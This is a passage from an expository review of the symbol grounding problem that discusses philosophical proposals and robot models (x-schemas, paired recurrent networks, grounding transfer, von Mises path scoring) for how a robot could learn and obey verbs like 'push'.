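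At this stage, the purpose of an action does not affect what the symbol means. If FOTOC turns left to avoid an obstacle, the symbol stands for the turn, not the avoidance, and it would stand for the same thing if FOTOC had turned at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi leave purposes out because they had rejected earlier proposals for relying on goals set by programmers.

The second machine still has to learn to reuse its stored symbols. Taddeo and Floridi explain this with Hebb's rule, which holds that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to activate the other. The earliest agents pair symbols with states haphazardly, and one state may get several symbols. If one pairing occurs more often than the others, that pairing grows stronger until the agent uses it consistently.

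Taddeo and Floridi appeal to an evolutionary algorithm to explain why agents would follow this rule without a programmer's help. In the algorithm, agents compete only with others in the same part of the environment and receive energy for features that suit that part. Where the environment rewards stable pairings, agents that form them will spread. Taddeo and Floridi offer this as one possible explanation and give no results from running the algorithm.

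So far every agent has a private vocabulary. In a thought experiment about how two agents could come to share a word, a population has to feed and to hide from three kinds of predator. One agent emits the symbol it has paired with the state of hiding, and another hears it and either opens its mouth or hides. Agents that hide at the right time are more likely to survive, and a rule like Hebb's strengthens the link between the symbol they heard and the state that their own hiding produced. Over many exchanges, the most useful symbols spread, and each comes to name a set of similar states in different agents, though its meaning for each agent remains that agent's own internal state.

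These exchanges also keep words from becoming too vague. A single agent might merge "turning left" and "turning right" into "turning", and later into "moving", but a population whose survival depends on the difference would keep the more specific words.

The predator case is more relevant to obeying commands than the laboratory case. Obeying a command means turning a symbol into a movement, and FOTOC on its own does the reverse. Only the agent that hears "hide" and hides turns a symbol into a movement, and it chooses between two actions that it could already perform.

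### Objections to the proposal

Taddeo and Floridi recognise that a robot's actions may flow into one another continuously, but set aside how this flow divides into separate actions. They assume that similar machines will divide it in similar places. This leaves out much of the difficulty with a word like "push". Limited hardware would group some forces together, but the borders between these groups need not fall near the border between a push and a shove.

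Under this scheme, FOTOC also cannot misapply a symbol. Someone who calls a donkey a horse has misapplied the word, but FOTOC's symbol stands for whatever state triggers it. If a faulty part made some right turns produce the "left" state, the symbol for that state would cover those turns too. It is also unclear what a solitary FOTOC gains from its symbols, because they don't affect what it does next. Wrong responses become possible only when agents start to signal to each other, and by then Taddeo and Floridi consider the grounding complete.

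They also seem to judge FOTOC more leniently than they judged the robot that plotted its distances, even though in both cases something in the design determines which actions count as the same. They answer that evolution could have produced FOTOC's levels of abstraction, just as it made certain plants turn towards blue light. This answer may work for an agent that evolved, but anyone who builds a FOTOC has to choose its levels.

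The philosopher Vincent Müller takes the point about error further in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015). He argues that symbols need right and wrong uses, and that nothing can be right or wrong for an agent without goals. If FOTOC has goals, someone or something gave them to it, and it faces the same objection as Kismet and others. If it has none, it resembles a sunflower following the sun. Nobody thinks the sunflower's internal states are meanings, so it is unclear why FOTOC's should be. Müller concludes that no solution can meet the Z condition, including the one proposed by the condition's inventors.

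Taddeo and Floridi could reply that a goal is not a meaning. Müller himself says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having semantics, and the condition as stated forbids only built-in or supplied meanings. But if the condition permits goals, much of their case against Sun and Mayo fails, because it relied on the goals and tasks having come from a programmer. So the dilemma succeeds against the condition as they applied it in their review, although a more permissive reading might survive.

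Müller reframes the question using the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problem of explaining mental abilities and the "hard" problem of why conscious experience accompanies them. For Müller, the easy problem of symbol grounding is how to explain the abilities and functions that go with meaning and reproduce them in artificial agents. The hard problem is how physical processes give rise to meaning at all. He thinks the experience of understanding is an essential part of understanding, so solving the hard problem would also require explaining consciousness. He considers only the easy problem urgent. The easy problem is close to Harnad's robotic version of the Turing test, which also concerns what a machine can do.

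### Steels's language games

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Luc Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if a working method, such as a classifier, can decide whether the concept behind the symbol fits an object. By this definition, robots have used grounded symbols since the early 1970s, when Shakey could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner.

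He concedes that Shakey did not settle Harnad's question, because its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" would mean for it. Like Taddeo and Floridi, he thinks the same of robots that learn from labelled examples, since people choose the examples and supply the words and concepts of an existing language. He requires the agents to produce both the categories and the words themselves, and to do so because a task makes the distinctions useful.

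His main example is a guessing game about colours. Two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One robot, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one. If the category has no name, the speaker makes up a word from random syllables, such as "wabado". The other robot points to the sample it takes the word to mean, and the speaker indicates whether the choice is right.

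After a success, the robots raise the score of the link between the word and the category and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. The robots use successful words more, which makes those words succeed more often. The categories have scores too. In experiments with 20 agents, the population settled on a shared vocabulary and succeeded almost every time. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking about them also learned to do it, but their categories differed much more between agents. Talking therefore affected how the agents divided up the colours as well as what they called them.

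Steels regards the symbol grounding problem as solved in the sense that researchers now know how to set up experiments in which groups of agents create their own grounded symbols. But he thinks perception will never ground a word like "serendipity", and he lists categorizing physical actions among the topics for future experiments.

His standard is easier to meet than the Z condition. The experimenters wrote the rules of the game, gave the robots a common aim and decided how the scores would change. Taddeo and Floridi had already rejected Vogt's version of the guessing game because, they argued, it only spreads symbols among agents that have already grounded them. This describes the naming stage fairly, but it fits less well when a robot creates a new category because it cannot otherwise pick out a sample.

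Müller asks for whom the guessing game is a success, given that the programmers defined success. He also repeats Searle's point that a model of lactation does not produce milk. Steels had answered Searle by comparing meaning to money. Coins and banknotes work because of agreements and institutions, and several European countries replaced theirs with the euro overnight without disruption. If meaning is like money, a robot made of any material can have it by playing the right part in the right system, but if meaning is like milk, the material matters. High scores in the game are compatible with both views.

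The names that agents develop in these games also differ from the kind of symbol Harnad had in mind, because they do not by themselves combine into statements. In an earlier stage of the same research, which *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* took from software to physical robots, the agents also built up distinctions and words for them. A later review, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, judged that the step from symbols linked directly to things to relations between symbols needed the most research.

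Steels and his colleagues went on to study actions. Steels and Spranger had one robot ask another to take up a posture, such as standing or sitting, and the population developed its own posture categories and words without human intervention. The robots could then adapt these to describe objects, as English speakers do when they say that a bottle stands on a table. Loetzsch and Spranger (2009), in *The Semantics of SIT, STAND, and LIE Embodied in Robots*, likewise had agents form posture concepts from their continuous sensory and motor data.

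In these games, a word from one robot makes another robot move, as a command does. But a posture is the end of a movement, so a robot that ends up sitting has obeyed "sit" however it got there. "Push" describes the movement itself and involves a second object. Steels, Spranger and colleagues (2012), in *Emergent action language on real robots*, set out what a command like "pick up the red block" requires. The robot has to perform the action and recognise it when others do, although it perceives its own movements and theirs through different sensors. It also has to identify the block and understand the block's role in the action.

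### Two formal arguments

If some form of grounding were logically impossible, no robot experiment could achieve it. Two papers from 2025 try to prove limits of this kind. The first, Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, models a language much like a dictionary. Each symbol *s* has a definition made of other symbols, and *C*(*s*) is the set containing *s* and everything one reaches by looking up definitions again and again. *G* is the set of symbols that get their meaning directly from outside. A symbol is groundable if

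*C*(*s*) ∩ *G* ≠ ∅

which means that at least one directly grounded symbol turns up somewhere in the chain of definitions. In a purely symbolic system, *G* is empty by definition, so no symbol is groundable.

This is correct, but it follows directly from the definitions. Someone who believes that symbols can get meaning from their relations to one another would reject the definition of "groundable", and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. The definition is also too broad. Under it, "zebra" could count as groundable for a robot that had grounded "stripes" but not "horse", although the robot couldn't distinguish a zebra from a striped shirt. By contrast, in the dictionary study by Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, a learner had to know every word in a definition.

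Liu then argues that no finite set *G* is enough. Liu uses a sentence *P* that amounts to "this sentence is not groundable", modelled on the one Kurt Gödel used to show that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete. Liu reasons that *P* cannot be groundable, because the system would then prove *P* false and so be inconsistent. But a system is inconsistent only if it proves both a sentence and its negation. "Horses are fish" is false but consists of meaningful words, and a system can refute it without becoming inconsistent. *P* could likewise be groundable and false.

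The claim that every finite stock of grounded symbols is incomplete therefore doesn't follow. The paper's final claim, that no fixed algorithm can carry out the whole process of grounding, relies on this one and also assumes that the system's starting rules determine all its later changes. That assumption leaves out whatever a robot learns through its sensors.

The second paper, Liu (2025), in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, treats grounding as data compression. A "world" is a string *g* of zeros and ones, and a system *S* grounds it if

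*K*(*g* | *S*) ≪ |*g*|

Here |*g*| is the length of the string, and *K*(*g* | *S*) is the length of the shortest program that produces it with the help of *S*. There are 2ⁿ strings of length *n*, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs short enough to save more than *c* bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Liu concludes that a system with no information about any particular world can ground almost none of these strings.

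The counting is standard mathematics, but the conclusion depends on treating every string as an equally good candidate for a world. Most long strings look like television static, whereas a recording of an arm pushing a cup compresses well because the movement is smooth. We can learn little from the result about worlds with that much regularity.

Under this definition, a robot that has stored a recording of a push would ground that world almost perfectly, because it needs only a very short program to reproduce the recording. This would hold even if all the robot could do was replay the recording while the cup slid away. The definition also does not involve words, so it cannot distinguish a robot that connects "push" with pushing from one that compresses recordings of pushes and has no word for them.

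Liu also applies Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than a certain bound. Liu takes this to limit the patterns that a learning algorithm can find. However, the theorem concerns proofs that a string has no short description. A system can prove that a string does have one just by producing it. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every string, but the definition of grounding requires only a much shorter description.

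A robot's program cannot deduce the details of an unfamiliar environment from its own code, so it needs information from outside. Harnad, Taddeo and Floridi, and Steels all assumed this from the start.

### Learning the word "push"

A person could guide a robot arm through fifty pushes, saying "push" each time, until the arm pushed cups when told to. This would not solve the symbol grounding problem under the Z condition, because the person would have chosen the movements and supplied the word. Under action-based semantics, the arm would have to push things without being taught the category, enter an internal state as a result, and attach a symbol of its own to that state. The state would have to reflect more than joint positions, which can be the same whether the gripper is moving a cup or passing through empty air. Only then could the arm learn the English word, by interacting with others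 who used it in situations that put the arm in a similar state.

Steels would let the experimenters arrange the situation, as long as the robots formed the category themselves. For example, one robot might need another to move a box that is too heavy to lift, so that the difference between pushing and lifting mattered to both. Steels observed that new agents joining an established population tend to learn the words already in use. By the same reasoning, a robot could adopt "push" from people instead of inventing a word, and work out what it covers through its own successes and failures.

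The arm could solve Müller's easy problem despite the fifty demonstrations if it could do what knowing the word enables people to do, such as push an unfamiliar object, recognise someone else's push, or treat a push that missed the cup as a failure. Whether the arm understands the word as a person does is part of his hard problem.

The two formal definitions are much less strict, because neither requires the arm to move when someone says "push". Under the first, "push" would be groundable if its definition led to a single grounded word, such as "cup". Under the second, a compact description of the fifty recordings would be enough.

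## Can the meaning of a verb be a routine for moving?

A robot arm that pushes cups when someone says "push" must connect the word with a movement. The simplest way would be to store a routine for pushing and run it whenever the arm receives the word. Harnad had left motor skills out of his account of symbol grounding, and in the 1990s a group of researchers at Berkeley began to fill that gap by linking verbs to such routines.

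A stored routine alone would not be enough to capture the meaning of "push", because anyone who knows the word can also recognise a push and tell it from a shove. A model of the verb has to explain how the same knowledge supports both acting and recognising.

### Executing schemas

*Modeling Embodied Lexical Development* (Bailey, Feldman and colleagues, 1997) describes a program that learns verbs from the actions of a simulated human figure, which moves objects on a table with one hand. As the figure acts, an informant says a single verb for the action. The program learns from these labelled actions to name new ones and to carry out commands.

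Bailey and colleagues call the figure's motor routines executing schemas, or x-schemas. A schema resembles a flow chart that can be executed, and it takes parameters such as direction, force and duration. The Slide schema, for example, moves an object across the tabletop. While the arm approaches the object, the hand takes a shape that depends on the object's size. A loop keeps the object moving until it reaches the goal, and a small side routine tightens the grip if the object slips.

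The researchers write schemas as Petri nets, a standard notation in computer science for processes that run at the same time. A Petri net has places, which stand for conditions, and transitions, which stand for events. A token in a place means the condition holds. When every place leading into a transition has a token, the transition can fire. Firing removes those tokens, puts new ones in the places that follow, and usually starts a movement. The hand and the arm can therefore move at the same time, and the next step can wait until both are ready.

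A schema differs from a recorded movement because its course depends on what happens while it runs. Narayanan (1997), in *Talking the Talk is Like Walking the Walk*, illustrates this with walking. The walker tests its footing, takes a step if the test succeeds, and repeats the cycle until it senses that it has arrived. The same schema produces different paths on different ground. A schema for pushing could likewise check whether the cup had slid away.

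Narayanan also used schemas to explain some of the grammar of verbs. "Jack is walking to the store" draws attention to a process under way, and "Jack has walked to the store" to its result. His program has a general controller with stages such as starting, continuing and finishing, and the grammar of a sentence activates one of them. This helps explain the old puzzle of why "Jack was walking" implies that he walked, but "Jack was walking to the store" does not imply that he walked to the store. In the model, plain walking produces its result after every two steps, while walking to the store produces its result only on arrival. Narayanan wrote these schemas by hand, so the program shows that motor routines could support such inferences, but not that people's routines do.

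### The link between verbs and schemas

In Bailey's model, verbs connect to schemas only through a short list of features called the linking feature structure. The list includes the schema's name, elbow motion, hand posture, force, acceleration and a few facts about the object, such as its shape. When the figure acts, the schema sets the values of these features. When the figure receives a command, the verb sets them and the schema runs with those values. The language side of the model never receives the angle of each joint at each moment.

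A verb can have several senses, and each sense assigns probabilities to the possible values of the features. The main sense of "push" specifies the Slide schema with the elbow extending and, usually, an open palm. Another sense, pressing a button with one finger, uses a different schema. "Shove", "pull" and "yank" all use Slide as well. Since "push" can use two routines and shares one of them with three other verbs, a routine alone cannot be the meaning of a verb in this model. The meaning is closer to a set of probabilities for which routine to run and with which settings.

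Bailey and colleagues required that any verb meaning the program learned also work as a command. If it learned that people use "shove" for pushes with high acceleration, the figure had to be able to shove something when asked. Terry Regier, an earlier member of the project, had trained a neural network to apply spatial words to short films, but such a network can classify but not act. Harnad's filters have the same limitation. The linking features remove this limitation because the program can read them in either direction.

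### Learning "push"

The program learns by a method called Bayesian model merging. It begins by storing each labelled action as a separate sense of the verb, and then looks for senses that it can combine. If *L* is the lexicon, meaning the whole collection of senses, and *T* is the set of training examples, the program looks for the lexicon with the highest probability given the examples:

*P*(*L* | *T*) ∝ *P*(*L*) × *P*(*T* | *L*)

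The term *P*(*L*) falls exponentially as the number of senses in the lexicon grows. The term *P*(*T* | *L*) is the probability that the lexicon would produce the examples. Merging two senses makes the lexicon smaller, which raises *P*(*L*), but it also makes the remaining sense vaguer, which lowers *P*(*T* | *L*). The program repeatedly merges the two most similar senses of the verb and stops when a merge would reduce the product of the two terms. If each additional sense divided *P*(*L*) by ten, for example, a merge would raise the product as long as it divided *P*(*T* | *L*) by less than ten.

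Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with four actions that a teacher labels "push":

1. The figure slides an object with an extending elbow and an open palm, at an acceleration of 6 on a scale of 10. The program takes "push" to mean just this.
2. A similar slide has an acceleration of 8. The program merges the two and now expects accelerations between 6 and 8.
3. The figure presses something like a doorbell with its index finger and a fixed elbow. Merging this with the slides would blur nearly every feature, so the program keeps it as a second sense.
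4. The figure slides an object while grasping it, at an acceleration of only 2. This is closest to the original sense, so the program merges it there. It now gives the open palm a probability of about 0.7 and the grasp about 0.3, and it concludes that acceleration doesn't matter for "push".

The researchers describe this example as a cartoon version of the real program, but it shows that the program can use a word after one example, as children often can, and that nobody has to tell it which actions are not pushes.

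The method also accounts reasonably well for the vague boundary between a push and a shove. "Push" now covers slides of any acceleration, while "shove" puts most of its probability on high accelerations. A very abrupt slide therefore fits "shove" better and a gentle one "push", and the program needs no exact acceleration to divide the two.

### Carrying out "shove"

When the program receives the command "shove", it selects the sense that best matches the current situation and copies that sense's settings into the linking features. These specify the Slide schema and high acceleration, but not the force, which depends on the object's weight. Without friction, a 3 kg box needs three times as much force as a 1 kg box to get the same acceleration. The speaker doesn't mention the weight and may not know it, so the schema takes it from a separate record of the state of the world, where the program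 keeps weights and positions.

This allows "shove" to have the same meaning for a cup and for a crate. Many details that a command leaves out do not need to be part of the verb's meaning, since the schema can supply them while it runs. This is easier in the simulation than it would be in a kitchen, because the program can look up an object's weight, which a real robot would have to estimate.

To test a simplified version of the model, the researchers generated 50 random runs of Slide and labelled them "push", "pull" or, for sideways movements, "slide". They trained the program on half of them. It merged the 12 pushes into one sense and the 9 pulls into another, but it kept two senses for the 4 slides, one leftward and one rightward. The program represents direction with a bell curve, and a single curve covering both left and right would also have covered every direction between them. Keeping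 two senses avoids the kind of averaging that would steer a cup into a vase.

The program labelled 22 of the 25 remaining runs correctly. In the other three, the direction lay between a typical slide and a typical push, and the program chose "push" because that word had been more common in training. The program also carried out all three verbs correctly from several random starting positions.

Bailey, Chang and colleagues (1998), in *Extending Embodied Lexical Development*, report a larger test, in which the program learned 18 English verbs from 200 labelled examples. It named 78% of new actions correctly and carried out 81% of commands correctly. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each command was scored by whether the program could recognise the action it had just performed. If it had learned a wrong meaning for "heave" and used it consistently, it would have passed.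 The errors were at least understandable, such as confusing "heave" with "lift".

The researchers also trained the program on verbs from Farsi, Hebrew and Russian. Farsi has one verb for moving something away and another for applying force without moving it. The program relied more on force and duration to distinguish these two verbs than to distinguish "push" from "pull" in English. It had trouble with Russian, where parts of the verb mark whether an action is complete and where the speaker is in relation to it.

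One weakness is that the program assumes features are independent. Suppose that half of the training examples are gentle pushes of small objects and half are hard pushes of large ones. The program learns that half of all pushes are gentle and that half of the pushed objects are small, but not that the two go together. It therefore treats a gentle push of a large object as just as typical as a gentle push of a small one. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a similar example, the correlation between object size and force for "push".

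The program also had a lot of help. The researchers wrote the schemas and chose the features, and the informant supplied only the verb, so the program never had to find it in a sentence. The figure could slide objects before training began, and the program learned which ways of sliding people call "push". The researchers regard this as a fair model of a child who can already handle objects, but they say an account of how schemas are learned is still missing.

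### Two networks that share a vector

Sugita and Tani (2005), in *Learning Semantic Combinatoriality from the Interaction between Linguistic and Behavioral Processes*, tried to do without either the routines or the features. They used a small physical robot with two wheels, one arm joint and a colour camera. Three objects stood in front of it, red on the left, blue in the middle and green on the right. The robot had to learn to point at, push and hit each object, which makes nine behaviours.

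A person steered the robot through each behaviour ten times by remote control, with the objects in slightly different positions. Each run took between 5 and 25 seconds, and a computer recorded 26 numbers three times a second. Three described the wheels and the arm, two gave their torque, and the other 21 summarised the camera image. The computer divided the image into seven vertical strips and recorded how much of each strip an object covered, the object's main hue, and the position of its lower edge, which indicates distance.

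Each command combined one of three verbs ("point", "push" and "hit") with one of six nouns ("red", "left", "blue", "center", "green" and "right"), which gives 18 sentences. The objects never changed places, so "push red" and "push left" called for the same behaviour. Each word was a separate input to the network, so the form of the word "push" didn't indicate its meaning or even that it was a verb.

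The model has two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry some information forward. One learns to predict the next word of a sentence, and the other learns to predict the next motor values and some of the next sensor readings. Besides its ordinary inputs, each network receives six numbers, which Sugita and Tani call the parametric bias, that stay constant throughout a sequence. Changing them makes the same network produce a different sentence or movement, so each sequence has its own vector of six numbers.

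Nobody chooses these vectors. The training program adjusts them together with the connections of the networks. If **p**ₛ is the vector of a sentence and **p**_b is the vector of the matching behaviour, the updates are

**p**ₛ(new) = **p**ₛ + δₛ + γ_L(**p**_b − **p**ₛ)

**p**_b(new) = **p**_b + δ_b + γ_B(**p**ₛ − **p**_b)

The term δ is a step that improves the network's predictions. For the sentence it is

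δₛ(new) = ηδₛ − ε(1 − η) ∂*E*ₛ/∂**p**ₛ

where *E*ₛ is the squared prediction error over the whole sentence, ε sets the size of the step, and η carries over part of the previous step so that the vector doesn't change too abruptly. The behaviour has an equation of the same form.

The terms with γ pull the two vectors together. Subtracting one update from the other shows that, ignoring the prediction steps, each round of training multiplies the gap by 1 − γ_L − γ_B. If both coefficients were 0.1, the gap would shrink by a fifth each round. The vectors don't have to become identical, because nearby vectors produce similar movements.

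To act on a sentence after training, the program keeps all connections fixed and searches for the vector that best enables the language network to predict that sentence. It then gives this vector to the behaviour network, which moves the robot while taking in new sensor readings three times a second.

### How the robot obeyed new sentences

Sugita and Tani trained the model on 14 of the 18 sentences. They left out "point green", "point right", "push red" and "push left", so two of the nine behaviours had no sentence attached to them. The robot still carried out all four sentences correctly.

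Two control experiments help to explain why. When the researchers trained the language network alone, the sentence vectors formed a regular pattern. The step from "hit blue" to "hit green" was about the same as the step from "point blue" to "point green". The vector of an untrained sentence could therefore be estimated from three others:

**p**("point green") ≈ **p**("point blue") + **p**("hit green") − **p**("hit blue")

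This regularity came only from how the words combine. The network had no information that "red" and "left" went with the same behaviours, and it treated all six nouns alike. When the researchers trained the behaviour network alone, its vectors formed nine clusters, with similar movements close together, but without a regular pattern of verbs and objects. This makes sense because a recording of the robot pushing something green has no separate parts for "pushing" and "green".

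Joint training gave both sets of vectors both properties. The vectors for sentences with the same meaning, such as "point red" and "point left", moved close together, and the behaviour vectors formed a pattern like that of the sentence vectors. All the behaviours share one set of connections, so moving some vectors affects the others. Pointing at the green object had no sentence to guide its vector directly, but the vector still ended up close to where the language network put "point green".

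In this test, the robot worked out which sentence went with a movement it had already practised, pointing at the green object. This is still more than memorising pairs, since it had never received a sentence for that movement. But the language was tiny, and the model trained on 78% of it. Holding out other sets of four sentences gave similar results, but performance gradually declined when the researchers held out more than four. Their earlier paper, *A Holistic Approach to Compositional Semantics* (2003), says that the experiment could not test stronger kinds of generalisation, and that the model needs to train on a large share of the sentences because it starts with no knowledge of grammar.

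The fixed arrangement of the objects also makes the words hard to interpret. The red object was always on the left, so the robot's behaviour cannot show whether it treated "red" as a colour or a position.

Sugita and Tani suggest that symbol grounding may be a pseudo-problem, because the model has no internal symbols to ground. It contains no separate representation of "red" that someone would have to connect to the world. "Red" has a meaning only through its place in "point red", "push red" and "hit red". They may be right about internal symbols, but the nine words are still arbitrary tokens that something has to connect to the robot's movements. The shared vectors make that connection, so the model looks more like a proposed answer to Harnad's question than a reason to drop it.

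### Commands defined by other commands

Harnad thought that most words could inherit their grounding from a few basic ones, as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes". Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, tested whether this works for commands. They simulated two robots, each with four wheels and two arms. They programmed one, the demonstrator, to perform certain actions, and a neural network controlled the other, the imitator.

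The imitator first learned eight basic actions and their names by copying the demonstrator. These included closing, opening or lifting either arm, and moving forward or backward. An algorithm compared the two robots' joint angles at every moment and estimated the forces that would bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator's posture. The network then learned to produce those forces when given the action's name.

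After that, the researchers taught the imitator new commands using only words. The first five combined two basic actions, for example:

GRAB = CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM

Three more built on these, for example:

CARRY = GRAB and MOVE_FORWARD

The imitator learned GRAB from its own responses to words it already knew, without seeing anyone grab or carry anything. The network first received the word CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and produced the forces it had learned for that word. The program recorded these forces without sending them to the motors. The network then received the word GRAB, and the program adjusted the network's connections to bring its output closer to the recorded forces. The program repeated the procedure with CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM.

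When the researchers later gave the new commands, the imitator carried out all eight. For PULL, it pressed both arms against an object and moved backward, dragging the object. The average error in its final posture was 0.05 for the five simpler combinations and 0.09 for the other three, compared with 0.08 for the basic actions. If these figures are in radians, they equal about three to five degrees. Ten repetitions with different starting weights gave similar results.

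The imitator was less accurate during the movement than in the final posture. This was true of the basic actions too, but the difference was largest for commands such as CARRY, which have two layers of definition. The words therefore conveyed the end of the movement more reliably than the path to it.

Averaging may be part of the reason. In the recordings for CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM, the arm not named may be doing little. Training one word on both recordings could leave each arm with a force between those in the two recordings. A weaker force would close the arm more slowly but could still close it completely, and another layer of definition would weaken the force again.

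The actions in this experiment also combine unusually well, because they mostly use different parts of the body. A robot can close its arms and drive forward at the same time. It can't combine MOVE_FORWARD with MOVE_BACKWARD this way, although a person can easily define a new word as "move forward and then back". The definitions couldn't express order, which even pushing a cup requires, since the hand has to reach the cup first. "Horse" and "stripes" don't have this problem, because both can be true of an animal at once.

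The network's only inputs are words, so after training, each command always produces the same forces. If the object slipped out of the robot's arms, the command CARRY would send the robot forward without it. Cangelosi and Riga accept this and other simplifications, such as direct access to the demonstrator's joint angles, because they are interested in how grounding passes from word to word. They show that a new command can get its connection to movement from commands the network has already learned, but it also inherits the limits of those commands.

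### What each model starts with

The three models differ in how much the designer builds in and how much the model learns. Bailey's program starts with finished motor routines and a list of features, and it learns which settings go with which verb. Because the list is short and the researchers chose it for this purpose, 25 examples were enough for three verbs. Sugita and Tani's robot starts with neither routines nor features, and it needed 90 recorded movements and 50,000 rounds of training to learn nine behaviours. Cangelosi and Riga's imitator needs no examples for a command such as CARRY, but it can learn only commands that combine actions it already has.

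When designers build in the features, they can inspect the result. Anyone can read in Bailey's lexicon that "shove" means a slide with high acceleration, and correct the entry if it is wrong. In Sugita and Tani's model, the meaning of "push" is spread over the arrangement of many vectors, and they say that the meaning of a single word is difficult to locate. But Bailey's program could never learn a verb that depended on a feature its designers had left out, such as whether the object makes a noise.

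None of the models would satisfy Taddeo and Floridi, because people supplied the words and chose the actions. Steels would object that the robots did not develop the words themselves. Bailey's figure comes closest to action-based semantics in one respect, because it receives a word while acting and attaches it to features of its own action, but a programmer supplied its routines and those features.

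### One sentence, many movements

In Sugita and Tani's experiment, each sentence had one correct behaviour, which always started from the same place. Ordinary commands can be carried out in different ways and from different starting positions, and later models in the same tradition handle more of this variation.

Ogata, Murase and colleagues (2007), in *Two-way Translation of Compound Sentences and Arm Motions by Recurrent Neural Networks*, used paired networks with a humanoid robot that moved its hand between four coloured areas on a table. The sentence "Move to white slowly" produced a different path from each starting area, including one path that was not in the training data. The model could also describe movements. In training, a fast movement between two areas took one second and a slow one took two. The researchers then showed the model a fast movement from yellow to red, followed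 by a fast movement from red to blue. When they asked for two sentences, it produced "Move to red fast. Move to blue fast." When they asked for one, it produced "Move to blue slowly." Both descriptions fit, because the two fast movements together took as long as one slow movement. Whether a movement counts as slow therefore depends on where we decide it begins and ends.

Yamada, Murata and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical Integration of Language and Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network*, separated colour from position. Their robot had a bell on each side, and either bell could be red, green or blue. "Hit red fast" therefore required moving left in some scenes and right in others. A single network received the words one at a time and then produced the movement, so there was no separate search for a vector. The researchers trained it on a third of the 144 combinations of instruction, scene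 and behaviour. In a computer test on the other combinations, its joint angles differed from the correct ones by less than 1% of their range on average, and by about 3% in the worst case. These results come from the best of ten trained networks, so a typical one would probably do worse.

A model can misinterpret a command and still produce joint angles close to the correct ones. Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, trained a model on recordings from a robot arm that grasped, moved and stacked coloured blocks. When the model failed on a new command, it usually produced a well-formed movement with the wrong block, or the wrong action with the right block. These movements resembled the correct ones, so the average error in joint angles stayed fairly low. The researchers evaluated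 the predicted movements without running them on the arm. Planning one movement took several minutes.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also changed the paired vector so that it constrains both the sentence and the movement, leading the two to develop a similar structure, while other parts of the network handle the details of the particular scene. Forcing a sentence and a movement to share a complete representation would be too restrictive, because many movements can satisfy "put red on green", depending on where the blocks are.

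*Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning* (2022) describes paired autoencoders, in which one network compresses and reconstructs descriptions, another does the same for joint movements, and training aligns the compressed versions. The original design allowed only one description per action, but a later version added randomness to the compressed versions so that several descriptions could go with the same action. In *Learning Bidirectional Translation between Descriptions and Actions with Small Paired Data*, Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues (2022) first trained the two networks separately on unpaired sentences and movements, and found that a small number of pairs was then enough to connect them.

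Sugita and Tani predicted that a larger language would need a smaller share of its sentences for training, and there is now some support for this. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues varied the vocabulary from three nouns and three verbs up to five nouns and eight verbs. Their model handled new combinations better with larger vocabularies, but it did badly at every vocabulary size when trained on only about 40% of the combinations. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, used a simulated robot that learned by trying things out, without demonstrations. Its commands, such as "push red cube", combined six verbs, six colours and five shapes, giving 180 possibilities. After training on 60 of them, the robot succeeded in 85.1% of trials with the rest. When there were only 48 possible commands and it again trained on a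 third, it succeeded in 29%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of vocabulary size, because training on a third of the commands meant 60 of 180 in the larger language and 16 of 48 in the smaller one. Each verb appeared in an average of ten training commands in the larger language, compared with four in the smaller one. The robot may have done better partly because it was trained on each word in more combinations.

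Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole", so that a robot told to "watch magenta pillar" had to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of ten robots had some early success with these commands, then got worse, and later improved again. Midway through training, the robot that the researchers examined in detail represented "watch magenta pillar" much like its other "watch" commands. One would expect this error from a learner that had begun to apply "watch" as a general word. Children go through a similar stage when they replace "went" with "goed".

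The robot received a reward when it carried out a command. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even by accident, a simulated tutor also told it which goal it was. This resembles Bailey's model, in which the informant names what the figure is already doing, but Tinker and colleagues' robot also had to discover the movements.

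## How can a sentence be turned into a score for possible paths?

Bailey's program and Sugita and Tani's robot both use a command to produce a movement. Another approach uses the command to judge movements. It turns the sentence into a function that gives every possible path a score, and a program called a planner searches for a path that scores well. As with Harnad's filters, the words are used only to check movements, but the planner keeps generating new ones.

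### Words as functions of position and direction

Barrett and colleagues took this approach in 2015 with their small driving robot, which learned words from paths that a person had driven. Their system represents the meaning of a preposition as a function of two angles. The position angle is the robot's direction from an object. The velocity angle is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction from the robot to the object. Ideally, "left of the chair" depends only on the position angle, whichever way the robot is travelling. "Towards the chair" depends only on the velocity angle, which should be close to zero wherever the robot is on the floor.

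Each function is a von Mises distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle. The score of an angle θ is proportional to

exp(κ cos(θ − μ))

where μ is the best angle and κ determines how quickly the score falls on either side of it. If κ were 4, a point 30 degrees away from the best direction would score 59% as much as a point exactly in that direction, and a point 90 degrees away would score 2%. "Left of" therefore fades out gradually, and nobody has to decide where it ends.

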